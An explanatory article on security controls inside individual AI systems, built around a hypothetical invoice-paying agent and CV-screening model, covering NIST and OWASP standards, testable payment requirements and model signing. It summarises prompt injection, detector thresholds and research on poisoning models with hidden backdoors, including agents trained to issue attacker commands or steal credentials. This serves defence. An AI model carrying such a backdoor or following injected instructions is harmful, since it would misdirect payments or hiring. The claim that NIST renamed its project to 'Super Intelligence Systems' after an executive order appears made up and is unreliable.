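# Security and trustworthiness controls inside individual AI systems

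## What a system-level control is

A system-level control is a safeguard that a team builds into one AI system to reduce a stated risk. Examples include a rule that stops payments to unknown bank accounts, a filter on incoming documents, and a requirement that a person approve an action before it happens. Standards bodies call these system-specific controls, to distinguish them from safeguards that an organisation provides once for many systems.

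An AI system is a model with its data, prompts, tools, credentials, interface and hosting, run for a stated purpose. The model is the trained part, which turns text or numbers into text or a score. Most of the rest is ordinary software. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, an open guide that more than 170 specialists keep up to date, states, "The model is not the system". A finding that a model resists some attack does not automatically apply to the application, document store and tools around it.

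Responsibility for controls also depends on who runs each part of the system. A company that rents a hosted model relies on the supplier to run it, but is still responsible for its own prompts, retrieved documents, tool permissions and monitoring. A company that trains or adapts a model is also responsible for the training data and release decisions. If only the supplier can build a control, the customer has to require it from the supplier and check the evidence.

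### Two example systems

A hypothetical company runs two AI systems. One is an agent, an AI system whose model can act through software tools as well as produce text. It reads supplier invoices and prepares payments. To look up an order or draft a payment, the model issues a tool call, which is a request for software to carry out the action. The other system scores job applications and takes no action of its own.

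| | Invoice agent | Applicant-screening model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts | A rented language model and its written instructions; the invoice inbox; purchase orders; the register of approved suppliers; tools that look up orders and draft payments; a credential for the accounting system; a review screen; logs | A language model that the company has trained further on its past hiring records; job descriptions; applicants' CVs; a database of scores; a ranking screen; the company's own servers; logs |
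| Users | Accounts clerks and the finance manager | Recruiters and hiring managers |
| Outsiders whose text it reads | Suppliers, and anyone who can email something that looks like an invoice | Applicants |
| Worst outcomes | Money goes to a fraudster; suppliers' bank details leak; payments stop and suppliers go unpaid | Qualified people of one sex, age or ethnic group lose interviews; applicants' personal details leak; an applicant manipulates the score |

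The invoice agent can cause harm with a single payment. The screening model causes harm when people act on its scores, and an unfair pattern may show up only across thousands of applications.

### Control, requirement, assurance

The vocabulary for safeguards is older than these systems, and much of it comes from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). This catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is mandatory for federal information systems and optional for everyone else. NIST defines a security control as any measure, inside one system or across an organisation, that keeps information confidential, intact and available and helps manage the risks to it. Privacy controls manage the risks to the people whose data the system handles.

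A control starts from a requirement, which in NIST's usage can be a legal obligation, a policy or any other expression of what somebody needs protected. For a single system, it is more useful to define a requirement narrowly, as a written statement of what a control must achieve, with a condition that someone can check. "The agent cannot draft a payment to a bank account outside the supplier register" meets this definition because a tester can attempt such a payment and see what happens, whereas "Payments must be secure" gives no condition to check. The control in this example is the software that compares the account with the register. Teams rarely write all their requirements and controls from scratch. They can start from a general catalogue and apply an overlay, a set of adjustments that adapts it to one kind of system.

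Assurance means "grounds for confidence" that the controls are effective. NIST considers a control effective if the team has implemented it correctly, it operates as intended and it produces the desired outcome. A correctly implemented control can still fail to produce that outcome. For example, the account check may have no coding errors, but if any clerk can add a supplier to the register on the strength of an email, money can still go to the wrong account. A description of a control is therefore poor evidence that it works. Test results and logs are better evidence, but they only show whether the control meets its requirement, which may be incomplete.

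### Who decides, and who builds

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) divides risk management into three levels: the organisation, the mission or business process, and the individual information system. In the imaginary company, for example, the directors rule that payments above €10,000 need approval from two people. The head of accounts payable turns that rule into a process and decides who keeps the supplier register and who gives the second approval. The agent's team then builds the system to hold these payments until the second approver has approved them.

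Reports go in the other direction. If the agent's logs show that approvers approve everything within two seconds, the fault lies in the process, perhaps in staffing, and changing the agent's code is unlikely to fix it. NIST presents the levels as a hierarchy but acknowledges that real organisations range from top-down command to consensus among peers.

NIST sorts controls by who builds and maintains them. An organisation provides a common control once, and many systems rely on it. For example, a central team builds, tests and monitors the company's login service, which protects both AI systems. Sharing the service saves money but creates a single point of failure. The account check in the invoice agent is a system-specific control, because the agent's own team builds and maintains it only for that agent. A system-specific control may not work properly with the common controls.

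A hybrid control is partly shared across the organisation and partly specific to one system. In NIST's example, the organisation issues a template for contingency plans and each system's owner adapts it. For the invoice agent, the adapted part would explain how clerks pay suppliers by hand while the agent is off. Hybrid controls go wrong when nobody is sure who is responsible for which part.

The wording of a control does not determine whether it is common or system-level, because one company might use a shared login service while another builds a separate login into every system. A team that inherits a common control also has to check its settings, since the same control may not work for every system. For example, a logging service that deletes records after thirty days might suit one system but be inadequate for another, where a rejected applicant might complain after sixty days.

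### Two meanings of "layered"

"Layered" security can refer to levels of responsibility, from company policy down to the individual system. It can also refer to several defences stacked inside one system, also called defence in depth, so that a later defence can catch what an earlier one lets through.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places defences throughout an agent's working cycle. Filters examine inputs, and a further check compares the agent's plan with its constraints. Permission gates and sandboxes (closed-off environments for running code) restrict its actions. Afterwards the system looks for anomalies, and tamper-evident logs cover every stage. Layered defences like these don't depend on layered policies, so a company can have a careful chain of policies that ends in a single weak filter, or five defences against a risk that its directors have never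 discussed.

Detectors trained on similar examples can miss the same attacks, and then adding another helps little. If three detectors each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were independent, one attack in a thousand would get past all three. It is better to combine defences that fail for different reasons. In line with this, the OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to assume that a malicious instruction can still get through to an agent, even after training, filtering and detection, and to limit what the agent could do with it.

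### Why ordinary software controls are not enough

When a conventional payment program rejects an invoice, a programmer can find the line of code responsible, but a trained model has no such line because it learned its behaviour from examples. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace a family of threats to machine learning's reliance on data and statistics. They contrast it with cryptography, where designers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. The machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no such proofs, and researchers have begun to prove limits on how well some popular defences can work. Developers therefore adopt many defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

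Test evidence also becomes outdated. A small change to a model, prompt, document source or threshold can alter how the system behaves under attack, so OWASP AI Exchange tells teams to version these parts together and retest after each change.

Language models pose another difficulty because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the same flaw in the old telephone network, where control signals travelled on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Moving the commands to a separate channel fixed this, and became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a field meant for data. Programmers can now write queries in a form that prevents the database from treating the input as a command.

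Vassilev and colleagues describe the language-model flaw as similar to the one behind SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this comparison is dangerous as a guide to fixing the flaw. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce a boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of one) from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of that text as data or train the model to prioritize its operator's instructions. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but don't create a boundary between commands and data.

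David C concludes that the flaw may never go away the way SQL injection largely did, and that designers should focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. If the remaining risk is intolerable, a language model may be the wrong tool. This argument is based on how current models work and doesn't prove that all future models will have the flaw, but a team building an invoice agent today can only use current models.

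Attackers exploit these weaknesses in four main ways:

- Evasion alters an input so that the model gives a wrong answer, as when someone adjusts a CV to collect an undeserved score.
- Poisoning corrupts the training data or the model itself, so that the fault is already there when the system goes into use.
- Data extraction uses queries to draw out information that should stay private, such as training records or the system's hidden instructions.
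- Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions; it is indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or message.

Indirect prompt injection threatens both example systems because both read text from strangers. David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Both systems still need ordinary controls, because attackers also target the servers they run on and the passwords they hold.

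A system can also fail with no attacker involved, which is why the literature speaks of trustworthiness as well as security. NIST defines trustworthiness as being worthy of trust to fulfil whatever requirements apply, and lists reliability, dependability, performance, resilience, safety, security, privacy and survivability among its possible attributes. The list omits fairness, which may matter most for the screening model. Qi and colleagues include it, along with transparency, accountability and alignment with human values. They also point out that these properties conflict with one another. For example, giving an agent more memory can make it more effective but put more private information at risk, so trustworthiness is best judged across the whole system.

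### Rules, detectors and two error rates

A deterministic control always gives the same answer for the same input. Permission rules are the usual example. For agents, software outside the model called a policy gateway often applies these rules to allow or deny each tool call. A probabilistic control, such as a trained detector of malicious text, is right only some of the time.

*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark that attacks payment agents, tests fixed rules on the agents' transfer calls. Across three levels, the agents made 25,640 calls and the rules denied 187. In 148 of those cases, the recipient was not on the approved list; the rest involved an invalid amount, a breached limit or a missing audit code. At a further level, the rules denied all 9,385 calls. Models often tried again after a refusal, but this gained them nothing. Repeated attempts might work against a detector, however. If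 a detector misses one attack in a hundred and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

The rules also allowed 25,453 calls, all of them from attack runs. The control was working as designed, because a deterministic control stops exactly what its rules exclude. A payment that satisfies the rules goes through no matter who prompted it.

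Two rates describe how well a control performs. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach their goal despite the controls. The false-denial rate is the share of legitimate requests that a control wrongly blocks. A control that blocks every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. *APort Vault* acknowledges that it cannot measure the false-denial rate, because every request in it came from an attack.

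*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) reports results for a system that scores each request for risk and denies those above a threshold. With the threshold at 25, the system stopped 99.91% of attacks but also denied 89.91% of legitimate requests. At 90, it denied only 3.60% of legitimate requests but missed about one attack in four. The authors chose 75, the lowest threshold they tested that denied under 5% of legitimate requests. Lowering it to 60 would stop 92 more attacks and deny 77 more legitimate requests. They therefore recommend a lower threshold to anyone who considers a successful attack more than about 0.84 times as harmful as a wrongly denied request.

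That ratio holds only for the test set, which contained roughly two attacks for every legitimate request. Real invoices would have a very different mix. The same tightening raises prevention by 8.42 percentage points and false denials by 13.87, so if one invoice in a thousand were hostile, the team would hold up about 1,650 honest invoices for each extra attack it stopped. That may still be worthwhile for large payments, since a clerk can release a held invoice in a minute and stolen money may never be recovered. It probably isn't for small ones. A team can use more than one threshold, and *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* suggests a stricter one for tools that change something than for tools that only read.

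## Turning a policy into testable requirements

Suppose the imaginary company's directors adopt the policy "no payment without authority". Staff can understand it, but a tester can't check it, because it doesn't settle who has authority, what counts as a payment or whether approval can come afterwards. The agent's team has to settle these points in writing, and it can do so in five steps:

1. List the system's parts and the threats to each.
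2. Select controls that reduce those threats.
3. Set the parameters, which are the values that a general control leaves open, such as a limit in euros or a list of approvers.
4. Write a pass condition, meaning what a tester must observe for the control to pass.
5. Name the test that will produce this observation and the record that will serve as evidence.

For the account check, the threat is an emailed invoice with a false bank account. The parameter the team sets is that the account number must match the supplier register exactly, so a matching name isn't enough. The tester submits an invoice with an unregistered account, and the system must refuse to draft the payment. The log entry recording the refusal is the evidence.

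A team that starts at the second step because published catalogues offer long lists of controls may build controls against threats its system doesn't face and miss one that it does. The fourth step often exposes gaps in the policy. If the team can't describe what a failure would look like, it probably has to go back to whoever wrote the policy.

### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST's catalogue contains more than a thousand controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen a basic control) for all kinds of information systems. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and set parameter values. Overlays are optional, and NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

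NIST plans separate overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, agents and AI developers. So far it has published entries only for predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data. They appear in an annotated outline that NIST (2026) issued in January for a workshop. One of the outline's two use cases is a system that reads CVs, predicts how well candidates will do and automates the first round of screening. The organisation updates the model after interviews and hires. This use case is very close to the applicant-screening model. The invoice agent falls under the planned agent overlay.

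To build an overlay, NIST maps the attacks and mitigations in its 2025 attack taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and then tailors the controls to the use case. Slides from NIST (2026) also list a sample risk assessment and a map from risks to controls among the planned parts of the series. These should help teams with the first two of the five steps above.

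NIST grades systems as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm that a security failure would cause, and it publishes a baseline, or standard set of controls, for each grade. The method in the outline depends on NIST's assumption that the AI system is of moderate impact and that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. Some entries may therefore contain only an enhancement to a basic control, without the control itself. If the imaginary company hasn't adopted the baseline, it would be refining controls that it doesn't have. NIST has asked reviewers for alternatives and intends to revisit the assumption.

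Every entry has the same fields, starting with the control's identifier, its name, and a yes or no for whether it belongs to the moderate baseline. The life-cycle field lists the phases in which the control applies (model training, deployment or maintenance), or "continuous" if it applies in all of them. The assumptions field lists what NIST assumes is already in place. The tailoring field can include recommended parameter values, changes to the control's wording, and AI-specific guidance. The last field lists attack identifiers, which are codes for the relevant attacks in the taxonomy.

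AC-06, least privilege, is the rule that people and programs get only the access their tasks need. It belongs to the moderate baseline and applies continuously. NIST assumes the organisation may already manage access to the AI system through a central identity service. The tailoring consists only of guidance, which applies the rule to services, models, pipelines and AI agents as well as to people. NIST suggests a separate identity for each training pipeline, monitoring agent and service that runs the model, and accounts that can reach only specific datasets, model files and computing resources. The attack codes are NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.013.

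For the screening model, a team could turn this guidance into the requirement "The scoring service cannot read past hiring records." The training pipeline needs those records, but the service that scores new CVs doesn't. A tester tries to open the records with the service's credential, and the control passes if the database denies access. The evidence is the denied request in the access log and a dated export of the account's permissions. NIST expects access needs to change over the life cycle, so the team should repeat the test after each retraining, in case someone granted temporary access and forgot to withdraw it.

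RA-05, vulnerability monitoring and scanning, also belongs to the moderate baseline and applies continuously. NIST assumes that the organisation can build on its existing scanning tools. The codes are NISTAML.024 and NISTAML.026. The general catalogue leaves each organisation to set its own scanning frequency. In the outline, NIST is more specific, recommending a scan at deployment, another after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and others "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". The first is clear, but the second depends on what counts as significant, and the organisation must still set the intervals for the third. NIST also asks organisations to consider machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, and model files.

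The screening team might therefore write: "A scan covers every library and model file before release, within 24 hours of any change to the model, training data or library versions, and at least every seven days." A tester can compare the dates in the version history with those of the scan reports, and a single change without a timely scan fails the requirement. These scans look for known software flaws and wouldn't reveal whether an applicant can manipulate the model into giving a higher score, so a pass on RA-05 is weak evidence that the system resists prompt injection.

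The overlays are running late. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, then moved the target to between April and June in its January outline. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group in charge, expected the predictive draft in the summer and the agent draft by early autumn. On 20 October NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), after an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST did not change earlier documents, so anyone searching for the project's documents needs both names. In early December the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays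 for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed no overlay draft later than the January outline, which contains eleven sample entries and names nearly fifty other controls under consideration.

### OWASP's verification standard

The security community OWASP has published the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) 1.0, which contains 191 requirements that testers can use now. Its 12 chapters cover training data, input validation, model changes, infrastructure, access control, supply chains, model behaviour, memory, agents, the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect models to tools), robustness to attack, and monitoring. OWASP deliberately leaves out governance and risk assessment methods, so a team still has to draw up its own list of threats.

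Each requirement has a level. Level 1 is for every AI system, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other systems that might attract sophisticated attackers. OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least Level 2. The screening model needs Level 2 because it handles personal data and influences who gets a job. The invoice agent also needs at least Level 2, and a company that pays out large sums might reasonably choose Level 3.

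The security consultant Mark Beard writes in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the standard is most valuable for its treatment of systems that go beyond chatbots, such as agents. The standard's chapter on agents covers execution budgets, human approval of high-impact actions, agent identity and kill switches, among other things. One of its requirements, v1.0-C9.4.3, reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Credentials are the keys or passwords an agent uses to identify itself to other software. Rotating them means replacing them regularly, so that a stolen one works only for a limited time.

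This wording specifies what must rotate and requires a schedule. A tester can ask for the schedule and compare it with the dates when the company issued new credentials. The team still has to choose the interval, make sure old credentials stop working, and decide what happens if someone steals a credential between rotations. A company that replaces credentials once a year would pass, even though a stolen one might work for most of that year. For the invoice agent, a stricter version might be "The accounting system refuses the agent's credential starting 24 hours after it was issued." A tester can check this by keeping an old credential and trying it in the twenty-fifth hour.

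The identifier includes "v1.0" because a requirement's number or wording can change between versions. OWASP locks each version on release and is already working on 1.01. It treats an identifier without a version as a reference to the latest text, so an old audit report that cites only "C9.4.3" could later refer to a requirement that nobody tested. A companion wiki gives audit steps, useful tools and known gaps for every requirement, which helps with choosing tests and evidence.

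The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 covers many of the same topics as AISVS but is organized differently. It groups its baseline security requirements under 13 principles, from design to the end of a system's life, and assigns them to roles such as developer and system operator. The imaginary company is a system operator for the invoice agent, whose model it rents. It is also a developer for the screening model, because it trained that model further. AISVS is easier for a tester to use, since each requirement specifies something to verify. ETSI's division by role is more useful in a contract with a model supplier, where the parties need to agree on who does what. With either standard, the company has to choose its own figures.

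### The operating boundary

The entries in these catalogues mostly deal with one safeguard at a time. A team also has to write down what the agent as a whole may do and within what limits, which is its operating boundary. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard form for this. Their Agent Reliability Profile is a working draft associated with MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. It describes the scope of a deployed agent D as a tuple, or ordered list:

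S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

The institution claims that the agent works reliably inside these limits and claims nothing about what happens outside them. Each element leads to tests that the agent can fail. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

| Element | Value for the invoice agent | What would count as a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T, autonomy tier | A person approves every payment | The logs show that approvers accept everything by reflex |
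| O, operating domain | Invoices in euros from suppliers in the register | The agent receives an invoice in dollars and carries on instead of stopping |
| A⁺, permitted actions | Read orders and the register, compare them with invoices, draft payments | The agent's credential also allows something else, such as editing the register |
| A⁻, prohibited actions | Release money, change bank details, grant access, email outsiders | A tester gets the agent to do one of these |
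| C, control envelope | The account check, approval step, logs and other safeguards | The documents name a control that the running system lacks |

Listing A⁻ separately gives testers specific things to attempt, even though Hsu and colleagues already count any access beyond A⁺ as a failure. The Profile sorts actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to undo, from fully reversible actions such as drafting something for a person to irreversible ones such as moving funds. Even so, Hsu and colleagues consider an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval riskier, on actions alone, than a fully autonomous agent that only reads. The invoice agent is therefore not low-risk just because it only drafts payments.

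The control envelope has six layers, with 55 named controls between them:

- **Model:** the agent writes out its plan before acting, flags irreversible steps and refuses work outside its domain.
- **Tools:** credentials allow only what the task needs, transactions have caps, and dangerous functions are out of reach.
- **Harness** (the software that runs the model and passes on its tool calls): people approve actions, a log captures every call, and each session has a budget.
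- **Environment:** the agent runs apart from other live systems, with limits on network traffic and a way to reverse changes.
- **Inter-agent**, for systems with several agents: software checks messages between agents and limits what one can delegate to another.
- **Control plane**, for agents built on a shared platform: the platform registers agents and tools, tracks their versions and releases changes in stages.

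Hsu and colleagues test the layers together because controls at different layers catch different failures. A prompt injection might change the model layer's plans and refusals, so the company shouldn't rely on that layer alone.

A Profile applies to one deployment, with a specific model version, tools, credentials and settings, and a change to any of these can void it. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a product that poses a different risk with read-only access in a test environment than with live credentials. They test whether the envelope exists as described but leave the institution and its regulators to decide whether it is strong enough, so an agent with weak controls could still have an accurate Profile.

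### "No payment without authority", worked through

To turn its policy into requirements, the company first has to define the terms. "Payment" could mean any release of money from the company's bank accounts, including refunds and deposits. "Authority" could mean that someone on a list kept by the head of accounts payable has already approved paying a stated amount to a stated account.

The team then lists the threats. A malicious invoice might contain instructions to pay at once. A fraudster might supply a false bank account or split a large invoice into small ones, and someone might alter a payment after its approval. The approval service could also fail. The table gives a requirement for each threat. The €10,000 limit is the directors' rule, and the other figures are illustrative.

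| Requirement | Parameters | Test and pass condition | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The agent can draft payments but cannot release them | Permissions: read orders, read the register, create drafts | Use the agent's credential to request the release of an approved draft; the accounting system refuses | Log of the refusal; dated export of the agent's permissions |
| 2. Money goes only to accounts in the supplier register | Exact match of supplier and account number; a new or changed account waits three working days and needs confirmation by phone | Approve one draft to an unregistered account and one to an account changed yesterday; the system holds both | Records of the holds; the register's change history |
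| 3. A payment needs one approver up to €10,000 and two different approvers above it | The limit applies to each supplier's total over seven days | With one approval each, €10,000.00 goes out and €10,000.01 does not; of two €6,000 invoices from one supplier, the second waits; a second approval by the same person doesn't count | Approvers' names, with times and amounts |
| 4. An approval covers only the payment that the approver saw | Fields: supplier, account, currency, amount; approval lapses after 48 hours | Change an approved amount by one cent, and leave another approved draft for 49 hours; the system holds both | The approved details, stored with the approval and compared at release |
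| 5. If the approval service fails, payments stop | The system waits ten seconds for an answer | Switch the service off in a test copy and request a release; no money leaves and a clerk gets an alert | Test record; copy of the alert |

The first requirement applies AC-06 from NIST's catalogue, the third applies AC-03 (access enforcement) and the fifth applies SI-17 (fail-safe procedures). NIST lists AC-03 and SI-17 as candidates for the predictive overlay.

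The accounting system and the software around it enforce all five requirements, so a tester doesn't have to predict how the model would respond to a differently worded email.

The third test uses two amounts a cent apart to catch a common programming error, coding "above €10,000" as "€10,000 or more". It is also the only test in the table that requires a payment to go through, so a system that never paid anyone would pass the other four. The team should therefore rerun a few hundred past invoices that were honest and properly approved, and set a limit on the false-denial rate, such as two in 500.

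Even if the system passes every test, the company could pay for goods that never arrived. If a registered supplier sent a false invoice and two approvers accepted it, the payment would count as authorized under the company's definition. To prevent this, the company also needs to require that invoices match purchase orders and delivery records. The tests also can't show whether approvers read what they approve.

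### Ageing lists and vague parameters

Checklists for AI can go out of date before they are finished. NIST took the attack codes in the January outline from its 2025 taxonomy. On 9 November 2026 Vassilev and colleagues issued a draft of the next edition, which is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the new edition focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. In September OWASP (2026) released a new version of its top ten list for language-model applications, along with a new Agent Control Standard. Pillitteri acknowledged that NIST's standards can't keep pace with AI, as Washington Technology reported. She presented the guidance as a basic playbook organisations can use to keep strengthening their defences.

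A requirement that a filter detect a list of known attacks becomes weaker with each new attack. The rule that the agent's credential can't release payments should also work against attacks that nobody has catalogued, as long as the attacker has to act through that credential. It would fail if someone widened the credential's permissions or connected a new payment tool, and the team can watch for those changes. The team should therefore review its threat list whenever a new taxonomy appears and test its permission rules whenever the system changes.

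The concern about vague parameters is stronger. The summary table in NIST's January outline shows guidance for all eleven sample controls, but a parameter value for only one (RA-05) and no changes to the controls' own wording. In much of the guidance, NIST asks organisations to "consider" something, which a tester can't check. NIST calls the entries illustrative, so later drafts may be more specific. General standards also have good reason to leave some values blank, since a small bookshop shouldn't have to scan for vulnerabilities as often as a bank.

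The blanks are a problem when a report records only that a company meets RA-05, because the reader can't tell whether the company scans every day or once a year. The company can easily avoid this by recording the chosen value beside each control, along with the reason and the name of the person who chose it. An auditor or customer who thinks a yearly scan is too infrequent can then object.

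## Protecting training data and model files

The invoice agent's payment rules apply regardless of what its model has learned. The applicant-screening model has no such safeguard, because its only output is a score, which depends on the records the company trained it on. The company also updates the model with new records after each round of interviews and hires. The team therefore has to protect the data and the model files at every step from job application to working model.

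| Step | What can go wrong | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect data | Nobody can tell where a record came from | Source records |
| Build the training set | Someone plants false examples or edits real ones | Data checks; restricted write access |
| Store the trained model | Someone replaces or copies the files | Signature; limits on access to the files |
| Load it on a server | The file runs hidden code | Safe file format |
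| Release it | Nobody knows what went into this version or who tested it | Bill of materials; approval of changes |
| Use it | The new version turns out to be faulty | Rollback |

### Source records, data checks and write access

A source record, also called provenance, gives an item's origin, its date of arrival and every later change. Each training example for the screening model combines a CV from an applicant with an outcome from a recruiter, such as "hired", so the CV and the outcome need separate records. If the company discovers that someone took over a recruiter's account in March, the team can use these records to find every outcome entered from that account. Without them, the team would have to throw away the whole training set or keep using data it no longer trusts.

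The team can check the training data and reject duplicate CVs, text that a human reader can't see, and outcomes with no matching entry in the personnel system. Checks like these catch errors and crude attacks, but a careful attacker may get past them. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden preference for a chosen subject in training data and tried 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data. None reliably stopped the attack, even when the filter was given a full description of it. In most of these experiments the attacker had produced the entire training set, so the result is most worrying for a company that buys its training data.

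Since checks miss some problems, the team should also limit who can add or change data. For example, a recruiter might be allowed to enter outcomes only for their own vacancies, and nobody should be able to edit a training set after its approval. *Sentry* (2025) extends digital signatures from models to datasets, which would let a training program reject altered data. To test the ban on edits, a tester tries to change an approved example with the training program's credential, and the storage system must reject the change.

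### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, so poisoning a larger model, which trains on more data, would take more work. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged this assumption. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained four sizes of model from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). They trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

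Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. This made 24 combinations, each run three times, for 72 models in all. The poisoned documents taught the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the behaviour was producing gibberish. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

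The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The company made its screening model by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further. Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning during fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-weight model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

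Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Anthropic acknowledges that the study's pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The pretraining experiments also left out the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and that training might remove a backdoor. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and included the later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial data, about 500,000 documents, for three models, then trained the models into agents with clean data. When the trigger was a kind of text that occurs in ordinary requests, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare trigger that the attacker had to plant,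 the figure was 10.5%. The backdoor had survived the clean training, but with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The figure of 250 therefore shouldn't be applied to harmful actions, although an attacker with many chances might find 1.4% enough.

Later work also complicates the claim that only the number of poisoned documents matters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents to make a hidden tool call that steals credentials. Across 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Draganov and colleagues found that the share mattered more for their hidden preference, since 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A model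 may need a certain number of examples to learn a narrow response to a trigger, while a general change in attitude may also depend on how much other training data there is, but this is a guess based on only a few experiments.

For corruption with no particular target, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the damage as a function of the poisoned share, ε. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

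Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

They prove that if the training objective varied smoothly with the share of poisoned data, a would normally be 2, so cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. In their training runs, a was not a whole number, and both a and C changed with model size and the length of training. A share that does little harm to one model may therefore do more harm to another.

The evidence on model size is also mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the poison made models favour one named entity over another, and larger models kept less of this effect after fine-tuning. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept under 15% of it, compared with about 40% at 65 million weights.

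The screening team can't count on thousands of honest CVs to dilute a few hundred planted ones. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 fine-tuning examples were enough to give a chosen phrase a negative meaning, which is close to what someone might want to do to a scoring model. A simple defence is to train only on applicants whom recruiters have interviewed. An attacker could still send hundreds of fake CVs, but each would have to win an interview before it entered the training data. However, the model would learn nothing about good applicants it wrongly rejected. The rule also doesn't stop an insider from falsifying outcomes, so the limits on write access still matter.

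### Signing and checking a model

Once the team has trained a model, it can sign the files so that a server can detect any later change. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation. It works like this:

1. The signing program computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
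2. It lists every file with its hash in a manifest.
3. It uses a private key, which only the signer should hold, to compute a signature over the manifest. It saves the result in a separate file beside the model.
4. The server that receives the model checks the signature with the matching public key.
5. The server hashes the files it has received and compares the results with the manifest.
6. If everything matches, the server loads the model. Otherwise it refuses.

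The server needs to get the public key from a source it already trusts. If the key came from the same download page as the model, an attacker who controlled the page could replace both.

Signers can also use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an account and records it in a public log, so they don't have to look after a private key for years. Google (2025) recommends it because it lets every user confirm they have received the same model. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to watch the log for uses of their identity, since an unexpected entry could mean someone else has signed in their name.

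A signature is useful only if somebody checks it. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual. The screening team should make its server check signatures automatically, then test the check by changing one byte in a test copy of a model file.

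The signature also has to cover the whole release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on releases in which the publisher signed the weights but not the templates and settings. Signing and checking the whole release prevents that attack. For the screening model, the signature should also cover the instructions that accompany each CV and the score threshold for an interview.

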